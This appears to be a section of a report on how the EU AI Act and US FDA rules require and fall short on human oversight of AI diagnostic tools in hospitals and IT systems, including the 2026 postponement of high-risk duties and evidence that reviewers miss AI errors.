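Deployers must also monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed presents a risk, they must suspend it and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. They must report a serious incident immediately, to the provider first. They must keep the system's logs for a period that suits its purpose, and for at least six months. Six months would have been long enough for AMIE's patients in Boston, whose charts the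 researchers read after eight weeks, but it may be too short for a missed cancer, which can take a year or more to come to light.

The provider needs deployers' reports on how its system performs in order to meet its duty under Article 72. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 72* describes that duty as monitoring performance systematically and using the results to update the risk assessment.

None of this yet binds a hospital that uses a diagnostic tool. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for many systems, but the EU postponed most of them in July through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council*. It gives late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities as reasons. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) dates the change from 27 July. As Cuatrecasas, a law firm, explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has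 been published*, there are now two starting dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include the triage of emergency patients
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, listed in Annex I, which include medical devices

AI that diagnoses patients will usually be a medical device, so the later date applies to most of the medical tools described so far. Articles 14 and 26 both move to the new dates. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, the delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, and duties that the amendment does not address keep their old dates. Article 72 is in a different chapter, so it formally applies already. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk are postponed, so Article 72 probably has little practical effect until those rules apply.

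Hospitals may need the extra time. *The EU AI Act* (Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues, 2026) cites an EU study in which only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready for their obligations. The amendment also lets the Commission limit some of those obligations before they begin, where a product's own safety law gives equal protection.

### IT and infrastructure

Most root cause analysis in computing falls outside the high-risk rules. Annex III covers AI used as a *safety component* in running critical infrastructure, such as power, water, gas and important digital services. But the 2026 amendment limits that term to components whose intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. Systems meant only to improve performance, efficiency, automation or convenience do not count.

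| What the tool is for | Likely position |
| --- | --- |
| Finding out why an online shop's checkout is slow | Not high-risk |
| Restoring an electricity supply sooner after ordinary faults | Probably not high-risk, if efficiency is its only purpose |
| Warning of dangerous pressure in a gas network | High-risk from December 2027 |
| Performing a safety function in a factory machine | Under machinery law |

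The provider determines the intended purpose, so the classification can overlook a diagnosis that has serious consequences. Suppose an ambulance service uses a general root-cause tool on the database behind its emergency call system. If the tool names the wrong cause, the system may stay down for another hour and people may die. A tool sold as a way to reduce downtime would probably not be classified as high-risk, so its provider would have no duty under Article 72 to find out how often it is wrong.

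Machines have moved to separate rules. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* requires the Commission to write the AI Act's design requirements, which include Article 14, into the rules for machinery. The Commission must also add four other articles, including Article 72 but not Article 26. A factory may therefore get a machine that people can oversee without having a duty under the AI Act to assign a trained person to oversee it. Workplace safety laws may fill that gap.

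One duty does apply to ordinary IT tools. Article 4 of the Act requires all providers and deployers to take measures to support the development of their staff's *AI literacy*, the knowledge people need to use AI sensibly. Before the amendment, they had to ensure that their staff had enough of it. An organisation can meet the current duty by offering a course, even if the course doesn't make anyone better at spotting a wrong diagnosis.

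### The United States

The FDA regulates medical devices, so diagnoses of computer faults are outside its remit. Since the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, US law has also exempted some medical software that gives recommendations to health professionals. To be exempt, the software must not analyse medical images or signals, and it must let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, with the intention that the professional does not rely primarily on the software. Tools that advise patients directly are not exempt.

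A tool like AI Consult, which comments on a clinician's written notes, might therefore need no clearance in the United States, whereas software that reads a mammogram would. This may be one reason LLMs are so rare among the 1,357 devices. It also means that a count of cleared devices leaves out many tools that give written diagnoses.

Most manufacturers of software that does need clearance use the 510(k) route, in which they show that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. According to Abulibdeh and colleagues, the FDA recommends prospective trials but does not require them even for high-risk technologies. Manufacturers can also agree a *predetermined change control plan* with the agency. *From scanner to scalpel* describes this as a plan that lists certain future changes to the software and how the manufacturer will develop and test them. This suits AI that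 changes often, because the manufacturer can make the agreed changes without a new application for each.

The FDA increasingly emphasises monitoring after launch, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*. However, *From scanner to scalpel* notes that individual institutions in many health systems still make the key decisions about validation, safety and oversight. A hospital can buy a cleared device and never check whether it works as well on its own patients.

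### A reviewer, or a reviewer who catches errors

BMJ Future Health (2026) reports that the FDA, the EU and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before anyone acts on them. It calls the assumption behind this recommendation fragile, because clinicians who already lack time and attention must now check software as well. The experiments with reviewers support that concern. Neither the AI Act nor the US exemption sets a minimum share of errors that a reviewer must catch.

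Suppose two hospitals each assign a trained doctor with the authority to overrule the same tool, but one doctor catches 80% of the escalated errors and the other only 30%. Both hospitals could plausibly claim to satisfy Article 26, because it requires competence and training but not a measured result. Training is a weak substitute for measurement, since flawed advice still lowered the scores of the physicians in Pakistan after 20 hours of training.

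Article 14 is meant to encourage awareness of automation bias, but a doctor can know about the bias in general and still not notice it in a particular case. The US exemption depends on whether a professional *can* review the basis for a recommendation, which doesn't guarantee that the review works. The physicians who used CORA could read every citation, yet citations that seemed to support a wrong answer still misled many of them.

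The rules can reasonably be defended. Article 14 requires people to be able to oversee a system "effectively", and a court or regulator could decide that someone who misses most of its errors does not meet that standard. Makers of some image-reading devices also test clinicians with and without the AI before applying for US clearance. But these tests do not show how a tired radiologist performs two years after the device goes on sale, because they take place before sale and the readers know they are in a study.

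Article 26 may also discourage organisations from looking for errors. Deployers must act when they have reason to think a system is a risk, and must report serious incidents that they have identified. A hospital that audits 600 cases a month will find more to report than one that audits none, and may look worse. The duty to monitor counteracts this only to the extent that the provider's instructions require active checks, such as random audits by independent experts. If the instructions only require staff to report obvious faults, a hospital can comply without learning about the errors that nobody noticed.

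US hospitals widely used the Epic Sepsis Model to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Clinicians could overrule its alerts, so a human was always in the loop. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite an evaluation in which the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis and raised alerts for 18% of all hospital patients. Staff could dismiss an unnecessary alert, but they had nothing to review for the patients the model missed. The number of missed patients became clear only through a comparison with patients' actual illnesses.

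Regulators could still ask for such evidence without changing the law. The technical standards for the AI Act, which are late, could require providers to test trained reviewers on cases with planted errors and publish the share that the reviewers caught. The provider could then instruct each deployer to repeat the test with its own staff, and Article 26 would oblige the deployer to follow that instruction.
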